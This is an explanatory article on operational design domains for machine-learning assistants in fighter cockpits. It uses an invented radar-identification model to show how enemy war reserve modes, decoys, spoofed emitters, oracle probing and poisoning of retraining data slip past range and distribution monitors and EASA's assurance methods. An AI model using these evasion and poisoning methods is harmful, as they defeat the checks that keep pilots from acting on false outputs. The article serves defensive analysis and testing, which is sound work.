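# Operational design domains for fighter cockpit AI facing enemy deception

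## What civil aviation means by an operational design domain

An operational design domain (ODD) is a written statement of the conditions under which a machine-learning component should work. It lists the relevant parameters, the range each may take and how often the values occur. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adapted the definition from SAE J3016, a standard on automated driving. To get civil approval for a component, a developer defines its ODD, trains and tests the component across it, and adds a way to check during flight that the inputs are still within it.

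Machine learning has now reached fighter cockpits as well. In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab flew a Gripen E with Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing, which manoeuvred the aircraft in practice long-range engagements and cued the pilot to fire. In 2026 cockpit AI flew on the Gripen E again and on the French Rafale. The civil idea runs into difficulty with these aircraft because they are built to face an opponent. Fog does not respond to the weaknesses of a landing aid, but an enemy who learns that a pilot's AI copes badly with some radar mode has every reason to use that mode.

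A developer could try to adapt the civil method to define a domain for AI that advises a fighter pilot. They could describe the enemy's behaviour inside the domain, state what the enemy is able to do and design against that, or restrict the AI's job so that less depends on getting the domain right.

### Why a trained model needs a stated domain

For conventional avionics, regulators rely on development assurance, which is planned work to show that engineers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. This works because engineers write down the intended behaviour before they program it, so a reviewer can check which requirement a piece of code serves.

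One invented example, much simpler than anything an air force would fly, is an assistant that identifies the radar that sent a signal. A receiver on the fighter picks up radar pulses. The assistant takes a few measurements of them and displays the type of radar, such as a long-range search radar or the fire-control radar of a missile battery. The pilot makes every decision and carries out every action, so the assistant is Level 1, assistance to a human, in EASA's classification.

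Engineers could build the assistant as a list of rules. For example, if the carrier frequency is between 9.2 and 9.6 GHz and the pulses come 80 to 120 microseconds apart, the assistant displays "radar A". Each rule has an author and a reason, and a reviewer can check it against the intelligence file it came from.

They could also collect many thousands of recorded signals, label each with the radar that sent it, and let a learning algorithm adjust a model's parameters until its outputs match the labels. Nobody then writes the boundary between radar A and radar B, because the model learns it from the examples. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) describes this as a new paradigm for design, in which an algorithm infers the intended behaviour from data instead of people specifying it in advance. EASA (2026), in a paper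 for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation directors, concluded that requirements handed down from aircraft to system to component may not fully describe what such a model does, and that its behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process".

So EASA adds a second kind of evidence, which it calls learning assurance. It consists of planned activities that give confidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the trained model meets its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalises, and is robust.

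EASA defines "generalises" narrowly, as performing well on data that the model receives only in service but that comes from the same distribution as the training data. If the assistant identifies 96 per cent of test signals correctly, that figure applies only to signals that occur in the same proportions and combinations as the test signals, so it can't be interpreted without a statement of the domain. EASA also asks for robustness, and its list of adverse conditions includes out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs, but the conditions in which it says performance "is guaranteed" are those inside the ODD.

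### Where the rules stand

None of this is binding law yet. EASA set out the method in a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, and published its second issue in March 2024. The paper lists numbered objectives for developers and suggests ways to show compliance. EASA can apply these objectives to individual certification projects while formal rules are being prepared.

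The formal rules are still in draft. On 10 November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the European Union's AI Act. The terms of reference for the rulemaking, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, name Issue 02 of the concept paper as its basis. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the draft was still awaiting EASA's responses. This first notice contains general standards, which EASA intends to apply to particular fields of aviation in a second notice. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) said the second notice was due in 2026, but it had not appeared when Ryan wrote.

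On 3 June 2026 EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and took comments until 12 August. It extends the paper to reinforcement learning, in which a program practises in an environment and learns from rewards, as well as symbolic AI and advanced automation, where the human may be remote or absent. EASA still labels it "Proposed Issue 3" on the consultation page.

Both drafts seem to keep the stated domain, though the evidence for this is second-hand. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, lists the operational domain among the main subjects of the 2025 notice. An unsigned essay on the opening chapters of Issue 03, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), reports that EASA keeps the domain at both system and model level and calls the pair a "proxy" for traceability. The term fits because a reviewer who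 cannot trace an output to a rule can at least establish that it arose inside the declared conditions. Neither account shows whether the objectives keep their numbers or exact wording. The labels used here, such as DA-03 and EXP-05, come from Issue 02, so a developer working to the newer drafts would have to look each one up again.

Issue 02 covers only models that the developer trains beforehand and freezes at approval, not models that keep learning in service. Aviation grades components by how much harm their failure could do, with level A the most severe. EASA will not at first accept models trained on labelled examples, like the radar assistant, at levels A or B, partly because there is no agreed way yet to meet some of the harder objectives at those levels.

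EASA wrote its guidance for aviation under the EU's Basic Regulation, which exempts aircraft on military service, including fighters. A military authority may adopt the parts of the method it likes, but it must decide for itself how to grade a failure that is harmless in peacetime flying but causes the loss of the aircraft in war.

### From the whole system to the data

The civil method starts with the whole system and narrows to the model. For the radar assistant, the system includes the antennas and receiver, the software that sorts incoming pulses into separate signals, the trained model and the cockpit display. EASA calls the model and the processing directly before and after it the "AI/ML constituent".

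Under Objective CO-04, the developer should document who will use the system, for which tasks and in which scenarios, including those where the AI performs worse than expected. This document also defines the operational domain (OD), the operating conditions for which the developer designed the whole system. EASA's definition covers "normal, non-normal, and emergency conditions". The assistant's OD might specify altitudes up to 15 km, any weather, a particular region, radars up to 400 km away and the fighter's own jammer switched off. Aircraft manufacturers have always listed such conditions, but EASA wants them stated more formally because someone will have to collect data that matches them.

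The OD is too coarse for that purpose. An engineer cannot tell from "radars up to 400 km away" which signals to record. Under Objective DA-03, the developer should therefore define the parameters of the constituent's ODD and trace them to the OD parameters where a counterpart exists. Distance in the OD becomes signal-to-noise ratio in the ODD, since signals from distant radars are fainter. Region becomes the number of radars transmitting at once. Pulse width has no counterpart in the OD and is included because the model takes it as an input. EASA's examples of such additions include camera contrast and the blur caused by vibration.

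An ODD for the assistant could look like this. All the figures are invented.

| Parameter | Meaning | Range | Distribution in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier frequency | Frequency of the radio wave itself | 2–18 GHz | Two thirds above 8 GHz |
| Pulse repetition interval | Time from the start of one pulse to the start of the next | 5–4,000 µs | Three quarters below 500 µs |
| Pulse width | Duration of one pulse | 0.1–100 µs | Four fifths below 20 µs |
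| Scan period | Time between two sweeps of the beam across the aircraft | 0.5–12 s | Half below 4 s |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | Strength of the signal against background noise | 5–40 dB | Nine tenths above 15 dB |
| Simultaneous emitters | Radars in reception at the same time | 1–20 | Half of recordings have five or fewer |

The ODD's ranges need not match those of the OD. For example, the receiver might still pick out a radar at 0 dB, but the model misidentifies too many signals that faint, so the developer starts the ODD at 5 dB. Between 0 and 5 dB, the pilot then has to rely on something other than the model. In exceptional cases, EASA also allows a range to be wider in the ODD than in the OD, where the extra data improves the model.

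Ranges can also depend on each other. A pulse cannot last longer than the interval between pulses, so a width of 100 µs is impossible with an interval of 5 µs, although the table permits each value separately. EASA's definition of the ODD provides for such dependencies, and a complete table would list them.

Under objective DM-01, the developer then identifies sources and collects data in accordance with the ODD. The data must meet quality requirements, including accuracy, known origin, completeness and representativeness. A data set is representative when its main characteristics have a distribution similar to that of the inputs in actual use. The developer divides the data into three independent sets for training, tuning and testing the model. Where recordings are scarce, EASA lets the developer add synthetic data from simulations. Synthetic data would probably make up a large share of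 the radar assistant's data, because an air force can record a neighbour's air-traffic radars every day but can seldom record a missile battery's radar while it guides a missile. The accuracy of the simulated signals would depend on how much is known about the radar.

No calculation can show that six rows are enough. Objective DA-07 requires the developer to validate the requirements, and EASA expects this to be done by review. Experts in the aircraft system and in model development examine the parameters, their ranges and their interdependencies, and judge whether they are correct and complete. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) observes that EASA does not specify the tools or processes for reaching its objectives, and offers its own sequence leading from the concept of operations down to the ODD. Such a sequence makes the reasoning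 easier to inspect, but it cannot supply a parameter that none of the experts thought of.

EASA plainly expects developers to leave out parameters, because it distinguishes a *novelty* from an *outlier*. An outlier is data outside the range of at least one parameter, such as a signal at 35 GHz in the example. A novelty is data that lies inside the ODD as written, but would lie outside it if the developer had described the domain properly, with at least one more parameter. Suppose a radar changes its carrier frequency from one pulse to the next, and none of the radars in the training data did so. Every pulse falls between 2 and 18 GHz, and the table has no row for how fast the frequency changes, so the signal counts as inside the ODD. Once somebody notices the gap, the developer can analyse it, add the row and extend the domain.

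### Range and distribution in flight

The last step is monitoring in flight. Under objective EXP-05, the system should be able to monitor whether its inputs stay inside the ODD, "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution". It should similarly monitor the model's outputs (EXP-06) and the confidence the model reports with them (EXP-07). Under EXP-08, the aircraft records the monitoring results, which the developer can later use for continuing safety assessment.

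Checking the ranges takes only twelve comparisons, two for each of the six parameters, which any flight computer can do. Checking the distribution is much harder.

Suppose the receiver measures a carrier frequency of 9.4 GHz, a pulse repetition interval of 3,000 µs, a pulse width of 40 µs, a scan period of 10 seconds and a signal-to-noise ratio of 22 dB, with four emitters in reception. All six values pass. But in the invented training data, intervals above 1,000 µs occur only with carriers below 4 GHz, and every signal above 8 GHz has an interval under 500 µs. Such a pattern has a physical reason. A simple pulse radar must receive the echo before it sends the next pulse, so its maximum unambiguous range is half the interval multiplied by the speed of light, which is 75 km for 500 µs and 450 km for 3,000 µs. The long-range search radars in this collection, which need long intervals, all happen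 to work at low frequencies.

The model therefore has plenty of examples of each value and none of the two together. It will produce a name all the same. An ordinary classifier divides its full hundred per cent of probability among the names on its list, and nothing in its construction guarantees that the leading name gets a low share just because the input is strange. (How a separate monitor might catch such a signal is a subject of its own.)

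The developer could have caught this case by specifying a dependency that requires the interval to stay below 500 µs when the frequency is above 8 GHz. A plain range check would then reject the signal. But six parameters form 15 pairs, and 57 groups of two or more, and experts will write down only the dependencies they think of. The developer also cannot collect a signal for every combination. Dividing each range into ten parts splits the domain into a million boxes, and a training set of 200,000 signals leaves at least 800,000 of them empty. Many are empty because the combination is physically impossible or because nobody builds such a radar. Others are empty because too few signals were recorded, and an engineer cannot always tell from the data alone which explanation applies.

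The distribution of inputs matters even when every input is within its range and resembles many in the training data. Suppose the model correctly identifies 98 per cent of signals above 15 dB and 80 per cent of fainter ones. If nine tenths of the signals in both the training and test data are above 15 dB, the overall test score is 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 80, or 96.2 per cent. If the aircraft then flies where the radars are further away and seven signals in ten are faint, the score falls to 0.3 × 98 + 0.7 × 80, or 85.4 per cent. The error rate rises from about one signal in 26 to about one in seven.

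A monitor that examines signals one at a time would miss this. To catch it, the monitor would have to collect signals for long enough to make a meaningful comparison between their mix and the one in the table. A civil operator can often wait that long, because shifts of this kind tend to come from a new route, a change of season or an ageing sensor. EASA's scheme deals with deliberate attacks on a model separately, under information security.

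## How an enemy changes the conditions the AI meets

In combat, much of what a fighter's sensors pick up comes from equipment the enemy controls. The enemy decides which emitters (sources of radio or radar signals) transmit and how, what objects are there to detect, and how its forces respond after watching the aircraft operate. The US Department of Defense's *Secure, Robust and Scalable AI/Autonomy*, an undated briefing on future battlefields, forecasts that all combatants will rely more on camouflage and decoys and that spoofing and deception "will be the norm".

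### Emitters and war reserve modes

A radar can transmit in several modes, each a combination of settings for a particular job. *Towards Radar Emitter Recognition in Changing Environments with Domain Generalization* (2023) treats the pulse repetition interval as the main clue to a radar's identity and lists six patterns. A radar may keep the interval constant, jitter it at random, slide it steadily up or down, vary it in a wave, step through a fixed series of values, or hold one value for a while and then switch to another. The invented radar assistant's ODD has a row for the interval but none for the pattern. If a radar that always used a constant interval starts stepping between 90, 130 and 210 microseconds, every interval is within the permitted range, but the signal is still new to the model.

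Developers can prepare for some changes. That paper describes a model trained on pulse data with three error ratios of 5, 20 and 40 per cent, and tested on four sets, the worst of which had ratios of 10, 50 and 80 per cent. The errors make the signals harder to read, but the researchers still had to generate the signals from patterns they knew. The paper also notes that public data sets hardly exist in this field because the emitters are confidential.

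A war reserve mode is a way of operating a radar or other emitter that its owner keeps hidden until war, because a neighbour can record anything a radar transmits in peacetime. The practice is old and not limited to Russia. The US Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 10-703*, on reprogramming electronic warfare equipment, cites a 1987 Joint Chiefs of Staff plan for wartime reserve modes and a policy from 1990.

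Crews can't practise with a hidden mode on the open air, and its first use in range of an enemy receiver may reveal it. An owner would therefore save it for a moment when surprise is especially useful. The developer of the radar assistant can't capture such a mode by flying more recording flights before then. A data set that matches a region's peacetime signals very closely can therefore stop being representative on the first day of a war.

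In 2022 American pilots seem to have met a war reserve mode. Twelve F-35s arrived at Spangdahlem in Germany on 16 February, eight days before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and stayed until early May. They collected signals from air defences in Ukraine and Kaliningrad without crossing the border. The wing's commander, Colonel Craig Andrle, said that the jet did not identify an SA-20, a Russian surface-to-air missile system of the S-300 family (Defense News, 2023). Intelligence had placed an SA-20 there, and Andrle had no doubt that it was one. He said it was operating "potentially, in a war reserve mode that we haven't seen before". The F-35 flagged the object, and ground staff updated the data and loaded it back into the jet. NATO aircraft could then identify and locate the system.

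Andrle said "potentially", so the war reserve mode is a likely but unconfirmed explanation. The case concerns the F-35's own identification system and is not evidence about how a learned model behaves. The pilots were lucky that the jet left the object unidentified, which alerted them to a problem, and that they had separate intelligence to compare it with. An ordinary classifier with no option to abstain would have labeled it as one of the types on its list.

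### Decoys

A decoy is an object or signal meant to be mistaken for something else. Some decoys exist only on a radar screen. The *EW Glossary of Terms* (2026), published by the Association of Old Crows, a professional body for electronic warfare, describes digital radio frequency memory, which captures an incoming radar pulse and sends back a modified copy.

A jammer can create a false target by copying a radar's pulse and sending it back modified, mostly by changing its timing. A radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return, and each extra microsecond adds 150 metres. If the jammer holds its copy for 10 microseconds, the false target appears 1.5 km behind it. The jammer can also fake the target's speed by shifting the copy's frequency, as a moving object does to an echo. For a radar at 10 GHz, a shift of 20 kHz corresponds to a closing speed of 300 metres per second.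 The copy otherwise keeps the radar's own carrier frequency and pulse shape, so the receiver has little basis for rejecting it. A cockpit AI that sorts radar tracks by aircraft type would then have to classify the false target.

Other decoys are physical. Russia, for example, has sent unarmed drones into Ukraine among its armed Shahed drones to make the defenders waste ammunition. These decoys are cheap, and some carry a Luneburg lens, a ball that focuses a radar pulse and reflects it back towards the radar. In theory, a lens only 20 cm across returns as strong an echo at 10 GHz as a metal sphere about four metres wide, so a small, light drone can be made to look much larger on radar.

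Decoys cause trouble for a trained model because they can differ from real threats in ways the model did not need to learn. Suppose a developer trains a model to separate drones from larger aircraft, and echo strength and speed are enough to do it on the training data. If that data contained no empty drones, training does not require the model to learn subtler differences, such as those between an armed drone and an empty one with a reflector. Its test score won't reveal this gap because the test data came from the same collection.

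The radar assistant only receives signals, so neither a delayed echo nor a reflector would affect it, but an enemy could deceive it with a transmitter on a truck that sends the same pulses as a missile battery's radar. A pilot who believes the display may fly around a threat that isn't there, or fire an expensive missile at the truck.

### Tactics

An enemy can also change what the model receives by using ordinary equipment differently. A missile battery might keep its radar off until the last moment and take its aiming data from another radar further back. The assistant then gets no signal from the battery, so its display looks the same as it would if the battery did not exist.

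An enemy who adapts to what the AI does is harder to plan for. EASA calls the basic method an "oracle" attack. The attacker gives a model a series of carefully chosen inputs, observes the outputs, and uses what it learns to design a more harmful attack. An enemy radar crew can watch what the aircraft does next, even though it can't read the cockpit display.

Suppose an enemy crew tries two settings on 20 approaching fighters each. With the usual setting, 18 turn away or start jamming, but only 6 do with the other. The crew will keep the second setting, even if it doesn't know that a model was involved. This method is slow and noisy, because pilots also act on other sensors and on their orders. An enemy who recovered the equipment from a wreck, or stole a copy of the model, could try thousands of settings in an afternoon.

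This kind of search makes the test score misleading, because the score is an average. Suppose the assistant correctly identifies 40 per cent of signals with one rare combination of values and 96.5 per cent of all others. If the rare combination makes up half a per cent of the test data, the overall score is 0.995 × 96.5 + 0.005 × 40, or 96.2 per cent. The weak spot lowers the score by only 0.3 percentage points, which is easy to miss. In peacetime the combination turns up once in 200 signals, but an enemy who has found it can use it every time. The assistant then identifies only 40 per cent of those signals correctly, even though each is within the stated ranges and resembles something in the training data.

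The enemy may also influence the next version of the model. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a study for the US Air Force, warns that an adversary can manipulate training data during retraining, when a developer updates a model to suit new conditions in the field. An enemy could do this to the radar assistant by transmitting misleading signals for months where the other side is sure to record them. If analysts label the signals wrongly, the false examples enter the training set.

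All of this is inferred from known attacks on other models, not from what an air force has observed against a cockpit AI. The National Academies think most attacks would probably come through access to the software and data, and that such conventional threats often outweigh those specific to AI. But their committee adds that an adversary can use camouflage, concealment and deception even when the cyber defences are strong.

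Air forces already hide tactics for the same reason they hide radar modes. The F-35 pilots in the Defense News article also wanted more simulators, partly to practise moves they don't want others to see. Those moves will be missing from an opponent's training data too. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, recommends testing military AI against battlefield conditions that were absent from its training, including by red-teaming, where testers play the adversary. Such tests are useful but limited by what the testers can think of.

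### Three kinds of deception

To judge an enemy's action against the ODD, we compare the resulting input with the stated ranges and with the training data. Suppose radar A belongs to a missile battery and normally transmits at 9.4 GHz with pulses 100 microseconds apart. As before, the figures are invented, and no training signal above 8 GHz has a pulse interval of 500 microseconds or more.

| Kind of deception | Example | Within the ranges? | Within the distribution? |
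|---|---|---|---|
| Outside a stated range | Radar A switches to pulses 4 µs apart | No, the minimum is 5 µs | No |
| Inside every range but outside the distribution | Radar A stays at 9.4 GHz and switches to pulses 900 µs apart | Yes | No |
| Inside both but false | A truck transmits at 9.4 GHz with pulses 100 µs apart and matches radar A's other values | Yes | Yes |

EASA calls a signal outside a stated range an outlier, and the system can detect one by comparing the signal with that range. Crude jamming often produces outliers too. If a jammer raises the background noise until every signal is below 5 dB, the assistant is outside its domain and the system can tell the pilot. The pilot loses the assistant's help, but the jamming has not made the assistant give a wrong answer.

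Most hidden radar modes would probably produce signals inside every range but outside the distribution, since a new mode usually reuses the same antenna and transmitter. Some of these modes are novelties, like the radar that steps between three intervals, because the ODD has no parameter that describes the change. Many changes of tactics also belong in this category, because the mix of signals can be unusual even when no single signal is, as when the enemy switches on fifteen missile radars at once or sends every signal from the assistant's weak spot.

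The imitation of radar A is a different problem because comparing the input with the ODD cannot reveal it. The truck sends the same pulses as radar A, so its signal matches the measurements that the ODD describes. The assistant displays "radar A", which is right about the signal but wrong about what is on the ground. A missile battery's radar can also copy a harmless one, as far as its job allows. Experiments are needed to show how often a monitor misses this kind of deception in practice.

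An imitation can be judged only on the parameters that somebody measures. Two transmitters of different makes might differ in how their frequency drifts within a pulse. If the developer adds that drift to the ODD and collects data on it, the truck's signal may fall outside the distribution after all. The enemy can then improve the imitation. The same applies to delayed radar echoes and decoy drones. A good copy falls inside both the ranges and the distribution, but a poor one can be detected if it differs on a parameter that the model or its monitor uses.

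### How civil guidance divides accident from attack

EASA's guidance sorts these problems by cause. Fog, sensor noise and faint signals are operating conditions, so the developer deals with them through the ODD and learning assurance. Deliberate attacks come under information security, for which Issue 02 of the concept paper has three objectives. The developer identifies information security risks that affect safety, including those specific to machine learning (IS-01), documents how it will reduce them (IS-02) and verifies that the countermeasures work (IS-03). Besides oracle attacks, EASA suggests considering poisoning, where the attacker tampers with data to change what the model does, and evasion, where the attacker makes small changes to the input that greatly change the output.

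The division isn't absolute. EASA's learning assurance objective LM-13 covers robustness tests with "adversarial" cases, and EASA suggests using software that imitates an adversary searching for harmful inputs. One of EASA's examples of evasion is someone projecting images onto a runway so that a visual landing aid alerts the pilot to an object there. The attacker never touches the aircraft's computers, and the attack works much like a decoy.

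The concept paper, however, refers developers of airborne systems to EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020) for the procedure. The developer identifies what needs protection and how an attacker could reach it, and assesses the consequences for safety. The developer then combines the severity of each threat with the difficulty of the attack, and adds protection until the remaining risk is acceptable. Every threat assessed is an "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction" (IUEI).

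AMC 20-42 does not define IUEI but refers to a glossary from EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards. It also accepts several EUROCAE standards as a way to comply, including the 2018 revision of *Airworthiness Security Methods and Considerations* (2015). The 2015 edition defines IUEI as human action that could affect the aircraft by accessing, using, disrupting or modifying electronic information or the aircraft's electronic interfaces without authorisation. The definition includes malware and the "logical effects of external systems", but excludes physical attacks and electromagnetic jamming. *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024), a rule for large aircraft proposed by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, keeps this exclusion in an almost identical definition taken from an American standards glossary.

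So jamming is excluded, at least under the definitions that address it explicitly. A separate EASA glossary more broadly covers deliberate electronic activities or communications "without proper authorisation", but its examples are accessing or changing computer systems, networks or data.

False emissions are harder to classify, because the definitions don't mention them. They arguably count as effects of an external system. The FAA lists GPS data among the possible sources of vulnerability, and a forged GPS message is a kind of false emission. But a GPS receiver expects messages in a fixed format from known satellites, so it makes sense to call a forged one unauthorised. A radar warning receiver picks up whatever is on the air. Nobody authorises an enemy's radar to transmit, and its operators don't gain access to anything by transmitting. A war reserve mode therefore seems to fall outside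 the definition, since the enemy is operating its own radar, in its own territory, as it chooses. It is less clear whether a truck that imitates radar A also falls outside it.

Military authorities cannot settle this by borrowing the civil rules. *Cyber Security*, from Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority, describes cyber security in aviation safety as protection against intentional unauthorised electronic interaction (IUEI). *Cyber Security for Airworthiness and Air Safety*, from Britain's Military Aviation Authority, requires the same threat to be considered throughout an aircraft's life. Both use a term that civil standards bodies wrote with airliners in mind. Armed forces do prepare for jamming and deception, but they have usually treated them as electronic warfare, separate from airworthiness.

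If battlefield deception belongs under neither heading, a developer could follow the civil procedure carefully and still produce little evidence about it. The engineers responsible for the ODD would describe the signals they could record or simulate, and the security engineers would protect the data files, software and maintenance laptops. Someone might include an imitated radar among the adversarial tests of LM-13, but that objective doesn't specify which deceptions to test or how capable the adversary should be. The assurance would still apply only to performance within what EASA in 2026 called the "declared operational domain", and an imitated radar passes every check of that domain.

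A rule classifying deception as an information security threat would help only partly. AMC 20-42 lets a developer accept some risks because the attack is difficult. This is sensible for an airliner, because few people have both the wish and the means to attack one. But misleading a fighter over hostile territory is part of an air defence crew's job, so the difficulty of an attack is a weaker reason to accept the risk.

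The US National Academies, by contrast, define "AI corruption" to include both deliberate and unintentional causes, from a server break-in to heavy rain on a sensor. They also cite a 2023 Pentagon directive on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that requires testing in realistic operational conditions, "including potential adversary action", which makes the enemy one of the operating conditions. The directive covers weapons, so it may not apply to an assistant that only advises a pilot, and it does not specify how a developer should describe the enemy's behaviour in an ODD.

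## The case for describing the enemy inside the domain

The simplest way to account for an enemy is to treat its behaviour as one more operating condition. The developer of the radar assistant keeps the civil method and adds rows to the ODD for threat types, jamming techniques, decoy types and the density of enemy emitters. The developer then collects data, trains the assistant and tests it as for any other condition.

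The best argument for describing the enemy inside the domain is that leaving it out is also an assumption. Werner and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) set out a table format for domains in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*. Any attribute missing from the table counts as having no effect on the system, and the developer has to check that this is true. A developer with no row for jamming has therefore assumed that jamming makes no difference. Adding the row means listing jamming techniques, and a reviewer who knows the enemy's equipment can then point out any that are missing.

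Civil domains also describe people the developer doesn't control. Werner and colleagues' domain for collision avoidance includes an intruder aircraft that may climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute. The intruder's pilot makes independent choices, though not hostile ones.

The engineering methods for this approach come from civil aviation and railways. They do not include an enemy in the domain, so applying them to the radar assistant is an extrapolation.

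### Enemy settings as rows in a table

Werner and colleagues adapted their format from ISO 34503, a standard for automated driving. Each row lists an attribute, its value and unit, and whether that value is included or excluded. An excluded value is a condition in which the crew must not use the system or must switch it off. The ODD of a trained model has two more columns, one for the distribution and one for the sensor that supplies the data.

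Four enemy rows for the radar assistant could look like this, again with invented figures and with the sensor column turned into a question.

| Setting | Included values | Distribution | Can the aircraft measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat type | Ten families of radar | Share of each family in the region | No, this is the assistant's answer |
| Jamming technique | None, or one of nine techniques | Seven tenths of signals unjammed | Partly |
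| Decoy type | None, or one of nine false transmitters | Nine tenths of signals genuine | No |
| Density | 0–50 enemy emitters per 10,000 km² | Half of flights below 10 | Only as an estimate |

The last column shows a limit of the approach, which is that a monitor in the aircraft could check few of the enemy rows. It can't check the threat type before trusting the assistant, because finding the threat type is the assistant's job. It can't rely on the receiver to recognise decoys either, because a decoy is only a problem when the receiver can't recognise it. Werner and colleagues allow attributes that no sensor measures, such as the weather in a camera image, and ask the developer to keep track of them during data collection. The enemy rows can shape the training and test data in the same way.

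The DLR team tried the format on PYCASX, an experimental collision avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress a very large table of advice. By their count, the domain for its horizontal part has 16 attributes, while the MLEAP research consortium's earlier domain for the same task has six. The earlier domain omits the type of the other aircraft, so helicopters could enter the training data without anyone noticing. This omission supports writing detailed rows. However, the team left the distribution column blank for every attribute that varies, because they had not yet collected the data. They checked the result against EASA's objectives but did not measure whether a model trained on the longer domain performs better.

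Their format also cannot express conditions that link several parameters or involve time. Describing a jammer that starts only after a missile radar begins tracking the fighter would require a condition that does both.

The civil method suits combat well in that it makes the developer test the extremes. Kaakai and colleagues, who introduced the data-centric approach in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, distinguish edge cases, where one parameter is at the end of its range, from corner cases, where several are. The model must behave correctly in both, as long as the combination of values is possible. The radar assistant's six ranges have 64 corners, some of them impossible. An enemy may well operate near a corner that peacetime signals rarely reach, so testing there is more valuable than the corner's peacetime frequency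 suggests.

### Ten billion cells

EASA expects the test data to cover the whole ODD, but does not specify how a developer should show this. The obvious method is to divide each parameter's range into bins and count the combinations. With ten bins each, the assistant's six parameters gave a million combinations. Adding four enemy settings with ten values each raises this to ten billion, and the 200,000 training signals could fill at most 0.002 per cent of them.

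Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a way to reduce such numbers. The developer first merges related parameters and works out which depend on each other, then removes combinations that are impossible or harmless. The developer divides the rest into cells, with smaller cells where safety depends on small differences. Coverage is complete when every cell contains at least one test.

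The researchers tried this on VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its five variables gave 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 cells, or about 55 million. They kept the other aircraft in level flight and ignored the system's previous advice, which left 100 × 32 × 60, or 192,000 cells.

The researchers then used the physics of the encounter to remove cells in which a near-collision was impossible. If the aircraft can climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute and the closest approach is *t* seconds away, a near-collision is possible only if the present height difference is below 100 + (3,200/60) × *t* feet. At 10 seconds, this limit is 633 feet. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically. That left 76,416 cells, a reduction of 60 per cent.

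An existing data set of 1.97 million rows covered only 2,001 of these cells, or 2.62 per cent. The low figure is unsurprising because nobody had designed the data for coverage, but it shows how little a large data set may cover even with very few parameters. The list of empty cells is useful because the developer can turn them into new tests.

The largest reductions in the number of cells would be hard to repeat against an enemy. Fixing the other aircraft's climb rate and ignoring the previous advice cut it by a factor of 288, while the physical limits cut it by only 2.5. A developer who wants to cover an opponent's choices can't hold those choices fixed. The physical limits also loosen if the other aircraft may climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute too, because the two rates add up. The height limit at 10 seconds then rises from 633 to 1,167 feet.

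Physical limits apply to the enemy too. No enemy can send a pulse that lasts longer than the interval between pulses, so the developer can safely remove cells that describe such a pulse. But Stefani and colleagues also let the developer drop very unlikely combinations if the certification authority agrees. That would be a mistake in combat, because an enemy may look for exactly the combinations the developer thought too rare to test.

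Another mismatch is that the method works only for parameters that are numerical or can be put in a meaningful order. Density qualifies, but threat type, jamming technique and decoy type are unordered categories, which Stefani and colleagues leave for separate treatment. A developer can still list the thousand combinations of the three, but has no reason to expect jamming technique 4 to resemble technique 5 in the way that a frequency of 9.4 GHz resembles one of 9.5 GHz.

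At 1,000 simulated signals per second, a simulator could test one signal in each of the ten billion cells in 116 days, compared with 17 minutes for the original million. This would show only that every cell had been tested once. Stefani and colleagues treat coverage as necessary but not sufficient for safety.

### Domains from recordings and from probabilities

Experts have trouble listing every dependency between parameters, such as the one between carrier frequency and pulse interval in the signal that combined a 9.4 GHz carrier with a 3,000 µs interval. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) derive the domain from recorded data instead.

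They place a bell-shaped function around each recorded point, with a value of 1 at the point itself and close to 0 far away. A new input gets one value, or affinity, from each recorded point. The total affinity is

α = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − α_N).

If three nearby recordings give 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 and the others give almost nothing, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.84. The input counts as inside the domain if the total reaches a threshold. The developer uses held-out recordings to set the threshold so that only a chosen share of valid inputs, such as a tenth, should fall outside. If the developer also has examples known to lie outside the domain, an algorithm narrows the bell curves near them until those examples score low.

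The researchers applied this to a collision avoidance system, using 622,110 recorded states for the vertical part and 385,925 for the horizontal part, and compared the results with a domain they already knew. More than 99 per cent of the test points that the method placed inside the domain belonged there. But it found only 59 per cent of the valid points for the vertical part and 46 per cent for the horizontal part, mainly because the recordings included no states from large regions of the domain.

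In another test they cut a region out of the vertical data. A plain envelope around the outermost points wrongly accepted 55 per cent of points from the gap. Their method accepted 4 per cent, and about half a per cent once it had examples from the gap. The odd signal at 9.4 GHz sits in such a gap, so the method would probably reject it even if nobody had written a rule for it.

This caution is useful against an enemy, because a new radar mode will often fall outside the recorded data, but the assistant would also reject many harmless signals. Christensen and colleagues say that unsafe conditions stay inside the domain if they occur in the data, and that they have not tested the method when conditions shift between development and operation, as they do in a war.

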